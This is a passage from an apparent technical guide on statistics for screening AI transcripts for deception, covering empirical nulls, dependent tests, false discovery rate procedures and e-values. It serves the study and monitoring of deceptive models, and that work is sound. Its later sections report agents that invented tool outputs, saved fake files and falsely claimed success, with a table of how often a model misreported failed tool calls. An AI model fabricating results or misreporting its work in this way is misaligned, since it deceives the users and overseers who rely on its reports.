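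The other option is an empirical null, which the auditor estimates from the screened items. Efron assumes that most scores near zero come from null items, which he calls the zero assumption. He fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram, letting its mean and standard deviation vary, and extends the curve into the tails. In one version, he fits a parabola to the logarithm of the histogram near zero. Because the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, the fitted parabola's curvature gives the standard deviation.

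### One breast cancer dataset, two nulls

The choice between the two nulls can determine whether there are any discoveries at all. Efron reanalysed a study that compared gene activity in two groups of women with breast cancer, seven with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight with a mutation in BRCA2. With the theoretical null, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% flagged 107 of the 3,226 genes as differing between the groups. But the central peak of the histogram was about one and a half times as wide as the theoretical null, and with an empirical null of that width the procedure flagged none. In a study of HIV, the peak was narrower than the theoretical null, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

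Efron suggests several causes for such mismatches. The women may have differed in age, race or general health, and measurements that should have been independent were correlated. Shuffling the group labels did not reveal the problem because the shuffled data gave almost exactly the theoretical null. In a deception screen, differences in topic, language or length between the traffic and the reference set could widen the distribution of honest scores in the same way.

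A strict threshold can let through many more false leads when honest scores are spread only slightly wider than assumed. Suppose that honest scores in the invented screen have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, and the auditor doesn't know. At the cut-off of 3.96, the expected number of false leads rises from about 4 to 16, and the false share from 10% to 32%. The lowest-scoring lead has a 52% chance of being honest, instead of 24%. Benjamini-Hochberg would increase the false share further, because the extra leads would count as evidence of more deception and lower the cut-off to about 3.82. The auditor would then have about 67 leads, 38% of them false.

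An empirical null would correct this. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 items, the estimated standard deviation was typically off by about 0.03. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it would be about 0.004 with 100,000 transcripts. But the correction would leave few leads. With a standard deviation of 1.1, a true 10% false discovery rate requires a cut-off of about 4.69, which roughly ten leads would pass.

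### Widespread mild deception

Fitting an empirical null to screened traffic relies on the zero assumption, which here means that deception is rare and confined to the tail. If a model often misleads users in small ways, those transcripts are part of the central peak, and the auditor fits the null to them as if they were normal.

Suppose 30% of the 100,000 transcripts are mildly deceptive, with scores averaging 1, and the rest are honest, with scores averaging 0. The mixture looks almost exactly like a single normal curve with a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1. An empirical null would match that curve and put the null share at about 100%. Benjamini-Hochberg would then usually return no leads, although 30,000 transcripts are deceptive. With a null from a sound reference set, the same procedure at 10% would return about 126 leads, nine of them false, and Storey's estimate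 would put the null share at about 80%.

The auditor cannot determine from the scores alone which null is right. A batch with no deception, in which honest scores have drifted to a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1, would produce nearly the same histogram. Efron acknowledges that the two-groups model has no unique solution without something like the zero assumption. The auditor therefore has to look at transcripts. Among 50 chosen at random from the whole batch, none would be deceptive if the honest scores had drifted this way, and about 15 would be if they had not. Reviewers could tell these cases apart if they had tool logs or similar evidence.

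Deception could plausibly look like this. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated unprompted deception from honest answers even more weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived almost as often in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

An empirical null can also let through too many false leads. If 100 honest role-play transcripts score as high as deceptive ones, they are too few to affect the central peak, so the fitted null stays the same. At the 3.96 cut-off they would add about 17 false leads and raise the false share to 38%. A transcript with a small local fdr computed this way is unusual for this traffic, but not necessarily deceptive.

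### Efron and his critics

Efron does not always recommend the empirical null. He used the theoretical one for the prostate data, where the central peak had almost the expected width. But he argues that thousands of simultaneous tests provide evidence about the null that a single test cannot, and that a statistician who ignores a histogram like that of the breast cancer data is open to obvious criticism. He also sees an advantage in the empirical null's absorbing small effects. In one of his simulations, 90% of the true effects were scattered closely around zero and 10% around 2.5. The empirical null gave nearly the correct probability that a case was uninteresting, while the theoretical null was far off. This argument is weaker for deception screens, because an auditor may care a great deal about mild deception, whereas a geneticist can usually ignore tiny differences between genes.

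Benjamini (2008), in *Comment*, objected that researchers often discard items before the analysis. The breast cancer study, for example, measured 5,361 genes but analysed only 3,226. Such selection distorts the centre of the histogram, which makes it "very precarious" to infer the tails from it. An auditor who screens only transcripts that an earlier filter found suspicious would have the same problem. Benjamini preferred a verified theoretical null. He also thought the ordinary false discovery rate was better for compiling a list, because the local fdr does not account for how items were selected. He considered the local fdr useful for deciding which leads on the list to pursue.

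Others questioned the assumption that non-null items are rare. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, regarded the local fdr as more fundamental than the p-value, but pointed out that when non-null items are common, Efron's estimates of the null are generally wrong, even with unlimited data. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, proposed instead estimating the null from the high-frequency part of the scores' Fourier transform, where non-null items often have little effect.

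Martin and Tokdar's *A nonparametric empirical Bayes framework for large-scale multiple testing* (2018) provides the most direct evidence that an empirical null can absorb real effects. They used an artificial dataset of 11,475 genes, of which 1,331 were known to differ. Efron's method found two of them. A fit that used the known answers found 249 genes, and their own method found 235, with 2% false discoveries in both cases. On the breast cancer data, their method estimated that 45% of genes were null and found 275 genes, while Efron's estimated that 100% were null and found none. They think some of the 275 must be real discoveries, because an earlier study had built a successful classifier from gene activity. But their method also depends on an assumption, that non-null scores have heavier tails than null ones.

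Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, worked out when a normal null can be learned successfully from the same data. If non-null items can have any scores, a method can match Benjamini-Hochberg with a known null only when the number of non-null items is below the order of n/log(n), where n is the total number of items. For 100,000 transcripts, n/log(n) is about 8,700, so 200 deceptive transcripts would not prevent this, but 30,000 would. Roquain and Verzelen call blind use of empirical nulls questionable once around 10% of items are non-null.

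The auditor's position is somewhat better than this worst case, because deception should only raise a detector's score. Roquain and Verzelen cite earlier work that estimates the null from the uncontaminated side of the distribution. In the example of mild deception, 30% of all transcripts are deceptive, but only about 6% of those scoring below −1 are, so a curve fitted to the low scores would come much closer to the honest distribution. This approach still assumes that the shape of the high tail can be inferred from the low one.

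In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) accepted Benjamini's point about selection and added it to his reasons for distrusting the theoretical null. He agreed that finding the right theoretical null was preferable but called it "the counsel of perfection", often unattainable in practice. He also endorsed using the ordinary false discovery rate to select the list and the local fdr to grade the certainty of each item on it.

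That division suits a deception screen. The right null is also easier to obtain there than in genetics, because an auditor can collect and check honest transcripts, but a geneticist can't easily find a set of genes known to have no effect. It makes sense to base the leads on a reference set and use the empirical null as a check. If the centre of the screened scores is wider than that of the reference scores or shifted from it, the auditor should read a random sample of ordinary-looking transcripts before deciding which null to trust.

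### When the estimates are too unstable

A local fdr is harder to estimate than the false share of a whole list, because it depends on the few items near one score. Soloff and colleagues knew of no method for estimating it with a guarantee for a limited number of items. Efron says there should be at least hundreds of items. In his simulation with 1,500 items, 150 of them non-null, an estimated local fdr of 20% was accurate to about 2 percentage points with a known null and about 5 with an empirical one. With 250 items, the error with an empirical null would be about 12 points, which is too large to be useful.

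The number of deceptive items matters as well as the size of the batch. In the invented screen, about 12 transcripts score between 3.9 and 4.1, including about three honest ones. Chance could easily make the total 9 or 16, so an estimate of the local false discovery rate from this bin alone could be 30% or 17%. Smoothing across bins helps, but not when very few transcripts are deceptive. If only 10 of the 100,000 were, the bin would hold about three transcripts. The true rate would be about 85%, but a count of six would give an estimate of 46% and a count of one would give 274%.

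The null is also hard to estimate in a sparse tail. A reference set of 27,000 transcripts, the minimum for Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, would on average have fewer than one transcript scoring between 3.9 and 4.1. The auditor would need about 364,000 transcripts to expect ten in that range. Fitting a normal curve to the centre avoids this requirement. By the same square-root rule, the curve's estimate at a score of 4 would typically be off by only about 6% with 100,000 transcripts. But that figure assumes that honest scores are still normal four standard deviations out, which data from the centre cannot confirm. If the tail is too sparse to check the curve, the auditor should rank the leads by score without attaching a probability to each.

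## When transcripts are not independent

The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate assumed that each honest transcript's p-value is independent of all the others. Real transcripts seldom meet this condition because many share a prompt, a set of instructions or a judge, so false discoveries tend to cluster. The theory of dependent tests comes from general statistics, and researchers have checked it mostly on genetic data, fraud records and simulations, not on deception data.

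### Where the dependence comes from

| Source | What the scores have in common |
|---|---|
| Near-copies of one prompt | Topic and wording, often from one template |
| Many samples from one prompt | The prompt's difficulty and its pull on the model |
| Turns within a transcript | Everything earlier in the conversation |
| A shared system prompt | Instructions, persona and tools |
| A shared reference set | The honest scores used for comparison |
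| One judge for all transcripts | The judge's habitual mistakes |

The number of independent items in a batch depends on how one groups them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them in one group. That rule reduced 195 prompt identifiers in one of the study's test sets to 75 groups.

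Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to a harmfulness test that sampled five responses from Anthropic's Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would carry about as much information as 547 independent ones.

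A judge's mistakes can make p-values depend on one another or make them invalid. Suppose a judge thinks the model made up one tool's error messages, so every transcript that uses the tool scores high. If such transcripts are as common in the reference set as among the transcripts being screened, each p-value is still valid, but the p-values are dependent. If the reference set has none, the p-values of the screened transcripts that use the tool are too small, and correcting for dependence will not fix that.

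### Positive regression dependence

In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a condition called positive regression dependence. This condition requires that a higher p-value for any honest transcript never make the other p-values more likely to be low. Deceptive transcripts can depend on one another in any way.

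Each false lead adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, where R is the number of leads. If small p-values tend to occur together, a false lead tends to appear when the list is long, and so counts for less. To make this exact, let p be the p-value of one honest transcript, m the number of transcripts and q the target. The transcript's average contribution is at most

(q/m) × [P(R = 1 | p ≤ q/m) + P(R = 2 | p ≤ 2q/m) + … + P(R = m | p ≤ q)]

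Each successive term allows larger values of p. Under positive dependence, larger values of p make short lists more likely, so P(R ≤ k | p ≤ kq/m) is at most P(R ≤ k | p ≤ (k + 1)q/m). Applying this inequality as we add the terms shows that the sum in brackets is at most P(R ≤ m | p ≤ q), which is 1. The contribution is therefore at most q/m, the same as for independent transcripts.

Groups of exact copies satisfy the condition if the groups are independent of one another. So do scores that all rise and fall with a single hidden factor, such as a judge's overall strictness on the day of the screen, and are otherwise independent. The condition can fail if the factor raises some scores and lowers others. It can also fail if a judge ranks transcripts against each other, because one transcript can then move up only if another moves down. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that the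 condition is often hard to verify.

### One reference set for every transcript

A shared reference set makes conformal p-values positively dependent. Bates and colleagues proved this for honest transcripts that are independent of one another and of the reference set, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

When an honest transcript's score is pooled with the n reference scores, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the transcript's, by exchangeability, and the rest form the reference set. If the transcript has the highest score, its p-value is small and the reference set lacks that score, which lowers the p-values of other transcripts. If the transcript has a low score, its p-value is large and the high scores stay in the reference set, which raises the other p-values. Honest transcripts' p-values are therefore positively correlated, but only slightly, with a correlation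 of 1/(n + 2) between any two.

The resulting guarantee holds on average over reference sets as well as over screens. Bates and colleagues measured how much the false discovery rate varies between reference sets, using standard outlier-detection datasets, a 20% target and at most 2,000 reference items. The table compares ordinary p-values with the corrected p-values they propose, which are designed to be valid for at least 90% of reference sets. The middle columns show the false discovery rate that one set in ten exceeded.

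| Dataset | Average rate, ordinary | Exceeded by one set in ten, ordinary | Same, corrected | Recall, ordinary and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 19% | 23% | 20% | 68%, 61% |
| Network intrusions | 19% | 23% | 17% | 75%, 68% |
| Mammography | 19% | 29% | 17% | 18%, 6% |
| Handwritten digits | 20% | 27% | 17% | 42%, 10% |

The correction costs little when the detector is strong and most of the recall when it is weak.

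With a stricter cut-off, the true false positive rate varies more between reference sets, relative to its average. For a cut-off of p ≤ t and n reference transcripts, this relative spread is about 1/√(nt). In the invented screen, the 10% target puts the cut-off near 0.000037, so a screened transcript becomes a lead only if it outscores all but two or three of the 100,000 reference transcripts. If the cut-off is the third-highest reference score, the screen would produce an average of between about 0.8 and 6.3 false leads for the middle 90% of reference sets. Reducing the relative spread to 10% would take about 2.7 million reference transcripts.

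### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

For p-values that may depend on one another in any way at all, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it is enough to run Benjamini-Hochberg with a smaller target,

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The proof divides the range from 0 to q into m slices of width q/m. An honest transcript's p-value falls in the j-th slice with probability at most q/m. If the procedure flags a transcript in that slice, the list must contain at least j leads, so a false lead there adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. Over all the slices, each honest transcript therefore adds at most (q/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) on average. Dividing the target q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m cancels this extra factor.

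For 100,000 tests the sum is about 12.1, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction reduces a 10% target to 0.83%. In the invented screen, this raises the score cut-off from 3.96 to about 4.90 and reduces the expected number of leads from 37 to about six. Bonferroni at 10% would find about eight. It also holds under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee, and its limit is stricter than the Benjamini-Yekutieli limit only from the thirteenth lead onwards. An auditor who expects a dozen leads or fewer therefore has no reason to prefer Benjamini-Yekutieli.

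The correction is also usually unnecessary. Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves wrote that it is "very often unneeded". They described the dependence that produces the worst case when every null is true as "quite bizarre". *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) notes that it is hard even to construct numerical examples in which the uncorrected procedure exceeds its target.

One of Benjamini and Yekutieli's examples has the same structure as comparing transcripts with a shared reference set. Researchers compared six groups of mice with a single control group and got p-values of 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.101 and 0.183. If the control group happens to be unusual, all six comparisons shift together, so the dependence is positive. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% makes four discoveries. The correction for arbitrary dependence would leave only two, even though Benjamini-Hochberg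 is already valid here without it.

Two alternatives avoid the worst-case penalty. Fithian and Lei's *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) adjusts the cut-off for each test separately, but an auditor would need a model of how the scores depend on one another. E-values, which measure evidence on a different scale from p-values, need no correction for any form of dependence.

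### Fifty copies of each honest transcript

The expected number of false leads can be correct even when almost no individual screen has close to that number. Suppose that the 99,800 honest transcripts in the invented screen come in 1,996 groups of 50 identical copies, while the 200 deceptive ones are all different. At the cut-off of 3.96, the expected number of false leads is still 3.7. But identical copies get the same score, so false leads now come in groups of 50, and only about one screen in 13 or 14 has any. Such a screen has about 34 true leads and 50 false ones, so about 60% of its leads are false.

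Benjamini-Hochberg makes this more frequent because it recalculates the cut-off from the p-values. Fifty copies of a transcript with the same small p-value lengthen the list of flagged transcripts, which raises the p-value cut-off for those same copies. A group of copies can then be flagged with a score of only about 3.73.

| | Independent transcripts | Copies, cut-off fixed at 3.96 | Copies, cut-off recalculated |
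|---|---|---|---|
| Screens with any false leads | 98% | 7% | 18% |
| Average false share in those screens | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| Average false share in all screens | 10% | 4% | 10% |

In the last column, the procedure meets its 10% target on average, as the theorem guarantees. But about four screens in five have no false leads, and the lists in the rest are typically at least half false, so no auditor would see a false share close to 10%.

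Near-copies are less likely than exact copies to be falsely flagged together. If scores within a group were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 and one honest transcript scored above 3.96, about 16 of the other 49 would also do so on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would be less than one. However, the normal model may understate the risk. If a phrase in a shared template triggers a judge's mistake, all 50 transcripts can score high together even if their scores are otherwise only weakly correlated.

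*Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) states that "FDR control is not FDP control", where FDP is the false discovery proportion in a single screen and FDR is its average across screens. The average is informative only if the FDP in individual screens stays close to it. Rare signals and correlated tests both make this less likely. According to *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021), weak signals do too. A deception screen can easily have all three.

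### How correlation changes the spread of honest scores

Efron showed that broad correlation, which a common system prompt might cause, can also make the honest scores in a batch more or less spread out than the standard normal distribution, even if each score on its own follows that distribution exactly. He approximated their variance in a given batch by 1 + √2 × A, where A is a random quantity with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the typical size of the correlation between two scores.

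In the breast cancer data, the typical correlation was 0.153. Efron compares this to ten independent groups of genes with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. If A equals 0.153, the standard deviation of the null scores rises from 1 to 1.10. In the invented screen, that increase raised the expected number of false leads at a fixed cut-off from 4 to 16. If A is negative, the scores bunch together and the screen produces fewer false leads than expected.

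Efron simulated 1,000 batches with the same degree of correlation, each with 2,700 null items and 300 real effects, and ran Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. The false discovery proportion averaged 9.1% overall, 3% in the 5% of batches with the narrowest central peak, and 29% in the 5% with the widest. An auditor can see the width of the peak, and if it is wide, the false discovery proportion among the flagged transcripts is probably above the target. An empirical null adjusts for the width if the peak consists of honest transcripts.

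But the width of the peak doesn't reveal small groups of copies, so the auditor has to search for duplicates directly. With 1,996 independent groups, the standard deviation of the honest scores would typically be within 2% of its expected value, and the histogram would look ordinary even if the screen were about to gain 50 false leads.

*Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Efron's idea. It proves that if we knew the actual distribution of the null scores in a batch, we could keep the share of false discoveries in that batch's list within the target under any dependence, because we would know exactly how many honest transcripts lie above each cut-off. In practice we have to estimate that distribution. The paper's method needs at least three scores per transcript and assumes that they are independent once we know whether the transcript is honest.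 Three deception detectors would violate this assumption if they tend to give high scores to the same honest transcripts.

### Testing groups instead of transcripts

The simplest way to handle copies is to test one transcript from each group, picked at random before anyone looks at the scores. In the example with copies, this leaves 1,996 honest transcripts and 200 deceptive ones. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% then puts the cut-off at about 2.45 and returns about 156 leads, 14 of them false. Recall rises from 17% to 71%. The gain is this large only because every removed copy was honest, so removing them raised the base rate of deception from 0.2% to 9%.

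The 10% now refers to groups. If the auditor reported every copy of every lead, the 14 false groups would become about 700 false transcripts, more than 80% of the expanded list.

A representative also works badly when members of a group differ. If a model deceives in one of 50 samples from a prompt, a random representative misses that sample 98% of the time. The auditor can instead combine the p-values of the whole group, but needs a method that allows for dependence. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, assumes independence, so fifty copies that each have an unremarkable p-value of 0.2 would get a combined p-value of about 0.0001. Bates and colleagues show that even a shared reference set can invalidate Fisher's method. When one test combines three times as many honest items as there are reference items, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%.

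Simes' method combines the p-values in a group into one, and it remains valid when they are positively dependent. It sorts the k p-values, multiplies the i-th smallest by k/i and takes the smallest result. If all fifty samples in a group have a p-value of 0.2, the group's p-value is also 0.2. If one deceptive sample has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 49 are ordinary, the group's p-value is about 0.005, fifty times larger. With a group cut-off of 0.007, the invented detector would catch about 26% of deceptive samples that are alone in a group of fifty.

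Simes' method is weak when the evidence is spread thinly over a group. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, where half the items in each non-null group of ten were outliers, Simes' method detected none of the groups and Fisher's method detected nearly all of them. On the mammography data, Fisher's method with ordinary p-values detected 60% of such groups at a 10% target, although testing items individually had detected only 18% of outliers at a 20% target. Group testing can therefore increase recall when deception is concentrated in certain prompts, but reviewers still have to find the deceptive transcripts within each detected group.

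A safer way to pool evidence is to give each group of transcripts a single score, as if its transcripts were turns of one transcript, and compare that score with the scores of honest reference groups built the same way. This makes the p-values coarser. A reference set of 27,000 transcripts makes only 540 groups of 50, so no p-value can be below about 0.002.

Grouping also matters when an auditor estimates a rate, such as the detector's false positive rate on honest transcripts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat a perfectly correlated group as a single observation. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Standard errors adjusted for groups tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values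 in language models. Resampling can also mislead at strict cut-offs. If no honest group in the data scored above 3.96, none will in any resample, so the estimated false positive rate will always be zero even though false leads can still happen.

### Bounding the false share itself

When the groups are unknown, an auditor can ask for a different guarantee: that the false discovery proportion exceeds some limit γ with probability at most α. Lehmann and Romano's *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* describes a procedure for this. It goes through the p-values from the smallest up, as Holm's method does, and stops at the first one above its limit. A list of i leads can contain up to γi false ones, rounded down, without breaking the rule. Writing g for that number, the limit for the i-th p-value is

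(g + 1)α / (m + g + 1 − i)

With γ and α both at 10%, no false lead is allowed among the first nine, so the limits for those leads are essentially Bonferroni's. The limit doubles at the tenth lead and rises by a similar amount every ten leads after that. In the original invented screen, the procedure would return about nine leads on average, compared with 37 for Benjamini-Hochberg. With 50 copies of each honest transcript, a group of false leads would enter the list less than 1% of the time. An auditor willing to exceed the 10% limit on the share of false leads in up to half of all screens could set α to 50% and get about two dozen leads.

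The procedure assumes a form of positive dependence, but Lehmann and Romano also give a stricter version that doesn't need this assumption. *Further results on controlling the false discovery proportion* (2014) describes more powerful procedures under a similar assumption. It also argues that when tests depend on one another, the chance of getting a list with too many false discoveries is more relevant than the average proportion of false discoveries.

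*Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) derives bounds that hold for every cut-off at once, but in its simulations the true proportion can exceed them when neighbouring p-values are positively correlated. The bounds would have to be looser to allow for strong correlation, and the paper leaves that extension to future work. If a batch is full of near-copies, the bounds are safe only after the auditor has grouped the transcripts.

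## Testing claimed behaviours across prompts with e-values

Screening transcripts can find individual cases of deception, but a developer who wants to prevent them needs to know when they happen. That requires a claim about a pattern, such as "when a tool fails, the model claims success in more than 5% of replies". Researchers now use AI investigators, agents that question another model and propose patterns in its behaviour, but many of these patterns are false. E-values, a general statistical tool, can limit the share of false ones. Google DeepMind has tried this on real models, though not on deception.

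### One deceptive reply or a pattern

Striking single cases are easy to find. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GLM 5.3 FlashX was supposed to return an Amazon purchase. It ran into login and API errors, invented tool outputs and return numbers, and claimed success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to download a file, wrote and saved a fake one, and reported success. All 11 agents in that study deceived users in some similar way.

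Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often a model misreports a failed tool call. They made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool, gave it a result it couldn't use, and had a judge classify the reply. Under a typical deployment prompt, 14.1% of 688 replies were dishonest. Nearly all of these presented an invented or unusable value as the answer, and the rest blamed a restriction that didn't exist. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

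| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| A value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| An outdated value | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An explicit error or timeout | 0% |

The claim that the model lies more than 5% of the time when a tool fails is true on average, but the model never lied when the tool reported the failure. A testable hypothesis therefore has to state which failures it covers, what instructions the model has, what counts as deceptive, and the highest rate of deception allowed under the null hypothesis.

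### Why corrections for a fixed list break down

Benjamini-Hochberg works on a list of hypotheses that the auditor fixed before seeing the data, but an AI investigator writes its list as it goes. It sends some prompts, reads the replies, forms a hypothesis, sends more prompts, and then refines or drops the hypothesis.

If the investigator tests a hypothesis on the same replies that suggested it, the p-value is invalid. Suppose it tries 50 kinds of prompt with 30 replies each, and the true rate of deception is exactly 5% for every kind. The chance that at least one kind gives five or more deceptive replies is about 55%. If the investigator reports only that kind, it will report a p-value of 0.016 or less, and a multiple-testing correction won't change that value because the list contains only one hypothesis.

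Fresh replies solve that problem but leave others. The investigator may keep sampling until the p-value happens to be small. It may also stop proposing hypotheses once it has found something, so the number of hypotheses depends on the results. Its hypotheses also overlap. For example, "when a search tool fails" and "when any tool returns nothing" cover some of the same behaviour, so their p-values depend on one another in unknown ways.

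### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. It is easiest to understand as a bet. The auditor stakes $1 against the null, at odds that give no profit on average if the null is true, and the e-value is the number of dollars the auditor ends up with. If the null is true, the chance of ending up with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above $1.

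An auditor who already has a p-value can convert it with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses before seeing the data. As *E-values* explains, this is valid because the area under the curve between p = 0 and p = 1 is exactly 1. A p-value that is uniformly distributed under the null therefore gives an e-value that averages 1.

In an invented example, the null hypothesis is that the model deceives in at most 5% of replies when a tool fails, and six of 30 replies are deceptive. The binomial distribution gives p ≈ 0.0033. With κ = ½ the formula becomes 1/(2√p), so the e-value is about 8.7. The table shows the e-values for other results.

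| Deceptive replies out of 30 | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.0033 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 21 |

If the true rate is 5%, the average e-value is about 0.82. It is below 1 because p-values based on whole numbers of replies are slightly too large. A smaller κ raises the e-value when many replies are deceptive and lowers it when few are. With κ = 0.2, six deceptive replies would give an e-value of 19, but three would give only 0.76.

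Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a similar formula turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of only 1/9. An auditor can often do better by calculating the e-value directly from the replies. If the auditor expects a deception rate of 20% and is testing against a rate of 5%, the e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.20/0.05 = 4 for each deceptive reply and by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for each honest one. Six deceptive replies in 30 then give an e-value of 66. The auditor has to choose the expected rate before seeing the data, and a bad guess can lower the e-value. With the same 20% guess, three deceptive replies in 30 would give only 0.6.

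The main advantage of e-values is that the auditor can multiply them across batches of replies, which is equivalent to staking the winnings from one batch on the next. If the null is true, each batch's e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier batches showed, so the product also averages at most 1. Two batches with six deceptive replies each give 8.7 × 8.7 ≈ 76, and three give about 665. The auditor may check the result after every batch and decide whether to continue, because no stopping rule can raise the product's average above 1 under the null. The product must include every batch, even one with a single deceptive reply, which would multiply the total by 0.56.

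### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. For K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of q, their e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K/(qk)

It then accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values as discoveries.

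With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 200, two discoveries need 100 each, and three need 67 each. A lone discovery would therefore take three batches like the one in the example. Two batches give an e-value of 76, which would be enough if at least two other hypotheses also reached 67.

This is more demanding than Benjamini-Hochberg, whose p-value limit for a lone discovery would be 0.10/20 = 0.005. The first batch, with a p-value of 0.0033, would already have met that limit. If an auditor has a fixed list of hypotheses, tests each one once and has reason to expect positive dependence, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg needs far fewer replies. With e-BH, a pattern with a true rate of 14%, the overall rate in Sethi and colleagues' data, would typically take about five batches of 30 to reach an e-value of 200. A pattern with a true rate of 45%, their rate for redacted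 values, would usually take one batch.

The extra replies buy a guarantee that holds under any dependence between the e-values, with a short proof. Let R be the number of discoveries. Each false one adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. The procedure accepts a hypothesis only if its e-value e is at least K/(qR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ qe/K. So in every run,

false discovery proportion ≤ (q/K) × (sum of the e-values of all true nulls)

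Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the average of the right-hand side is at most q. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Dependence therefore doesn't complicate this proof as it did the one for Benjamini-Hochberg.

Two extensions follow from the same inequality. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-values for the true nulls don't each have to average at most 1, as long as their averages add up to at most K. Wang and Ramdas show that an auditor may look at the results and choose which discoveries to report, for any reason, if every e-value in the chosen set is at least K/(q × size of the set). In the example with 20 hypotheses, an auditor can publish only the two most alarming patterns if both have e-values of at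 least 100. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every method that controls the false discovery rate is equivalent to e-BH with some choice of e-values.

In practice, e-BH tends to be too conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the procedure's actual false discovery rate is often much lower than the target, so it misses discoveries. One reason is that the procedure only checks whether an e-value passes one of the limits K/q, K/(2q), K/(3q) and so on, and any excess above the limit has no effect. Wang and Ramdas allow an auditor who knows how the e-values are distributed under the null to multiply them by a "boosting" factor that makes up for this. They say factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings.

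### How often AI investigators are wrong

The main test of these methods on AI models is the study by Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in November 2026. It used five tasks, none of which concerned deception. In one, an investigator had to find dishes for which a model writes a shorter recipe in English than in French more than 10% of the time. In others, it looked for topics on which a model states contested claims without hedging, prompts that make an image model draw orange cats or right-handed people unusually often, and patterns that an image model can or can't mirror correctly.

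The researchers first tried five methods that perform no statistical tests. In the simplest, self-report, the target model describes its own behaviour. The most elaborate, an "investigator agent", keeps a log of all prompts and replies and uses it to plan the next batch. Averaged over the tasks, these methods had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95, and self-report was among the worst. In one run, an image model's description of itself led to the claim that it often fails to mirror dense patterns or patterns on dark backgrounds. When the researchers checked this claim, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

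The results also depended on which AI model did the investigating. On the recipe task, a method that adapts its prompts to earlier replies had an estimated false discovery rate of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The investigator agent showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 19% for Gemini and 45% for Claude. An auditor who changes the investigating model can't assume that a method will be as reliable as before.

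Madras and colleagues then wrapped each method in e-BH. Each method spent half its prompt budget on proposing hypotheses and the other half on fresh tests of them, and the researchers used e-BH with a 10% target to choose which to keep. This lowered the average false discovery rate to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries for the same budget. On the handedness task, however, four of the five wrapped methods still had estimated false discovery rates between 17% and 29%. The researchers suspect that some of the hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

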